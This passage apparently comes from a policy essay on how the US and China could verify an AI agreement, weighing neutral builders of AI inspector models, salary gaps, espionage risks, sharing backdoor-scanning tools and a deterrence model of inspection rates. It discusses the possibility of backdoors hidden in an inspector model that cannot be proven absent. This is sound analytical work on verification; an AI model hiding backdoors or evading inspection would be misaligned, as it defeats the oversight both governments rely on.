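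International bodies accounted for only 21% of arrangements, but for 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, in which one party suspects another. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in hostile situations. Thirteen is a small number, though, and some of these procedures may never have been used. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

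An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be bilateral, so the record suggests that each would want its own inspectors. The database shows who carries out inspections, but someone else may build the equipment. UNSCOM, for example, was an international body, but Gellman reported on equipment that Americans had installed for it.

A neutral builder would need people skilled enough to find what the leading power could hide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the main nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers working on advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty could provide for higher salaries, but the best candidates would probably come from companies in the two countries that distrust each other.

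Neutrality can also provide cover for spying. GPDel observes that companies based in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive to foreign intelligence services. In 2020 Swiss law still allowed a foreign service to use such a company to spy on other countries, provided the Swiss service took part. A neutral builder would have to let both states examine its staff, code and finances, and even then each might suspect that the other had already infiltrated it.

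### Should the leader share its technology?

The leading power could narrow the capability gap by teaching its rival how to examine a model. It could share scanners and sample models with backdoors for the rival to find, and train the engineers who would vet the inspector. The rival would then know that cheating had become riskier for the leader. If this persuaded the rival to accept inspection, the leader would get reliable information about the rival's weapons or AI programmes, which it could not get by keeping its methods secret.

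The main argument against sharing is that it could help the rival catch up. People who know how to look inside a model may also know how to build a better one, and how to hide things in it. An inspector that ran on advanced chips would put some of those chips in the rival's hands. Congress is moving to tighten export controls. Besides the Chip Security Act, the defence bill is due to include a measure that would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another that would restrict chipmaking machines. In 2025 the chairman of the House committee on China objected even to sales of the H20, because he feared that China would use American chips to train military AI.

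In the invented example built on Coe and Vaynman's model, inspection that exposes no secrets deters cheating if it detects 31% of failed attempts to arm. This assumes that a host that tries to arm has a 10% chance of success in each period. If shared technology raised that chance to 15%, inspection would have to detect 63% of failed attempts, and at 20% it would have to detect all of them.

Despite these figures, the leader could share an older model and the tools for examining it, while keeping its newest work to itself. An inspector that reads factory records does not need the best model available, and a scanner is probably less useful to a rival than the recipe for training an advanced model. But an inspector using the older model would miss more violations than a newer one, and some of the tools might still help the rival.

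The two sides could instead let the less advanced state build the inspector. The leader would give away no technology and would be better able than its rival to find a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues' proof applies to any builder, so the leader could not be certain the model was clean. American officials would also have to let a Chinese model read secret American files, even if it ran on American chips in a sealed room. Congress would probably find that as hard to accept as Beijing would find an American inspector.
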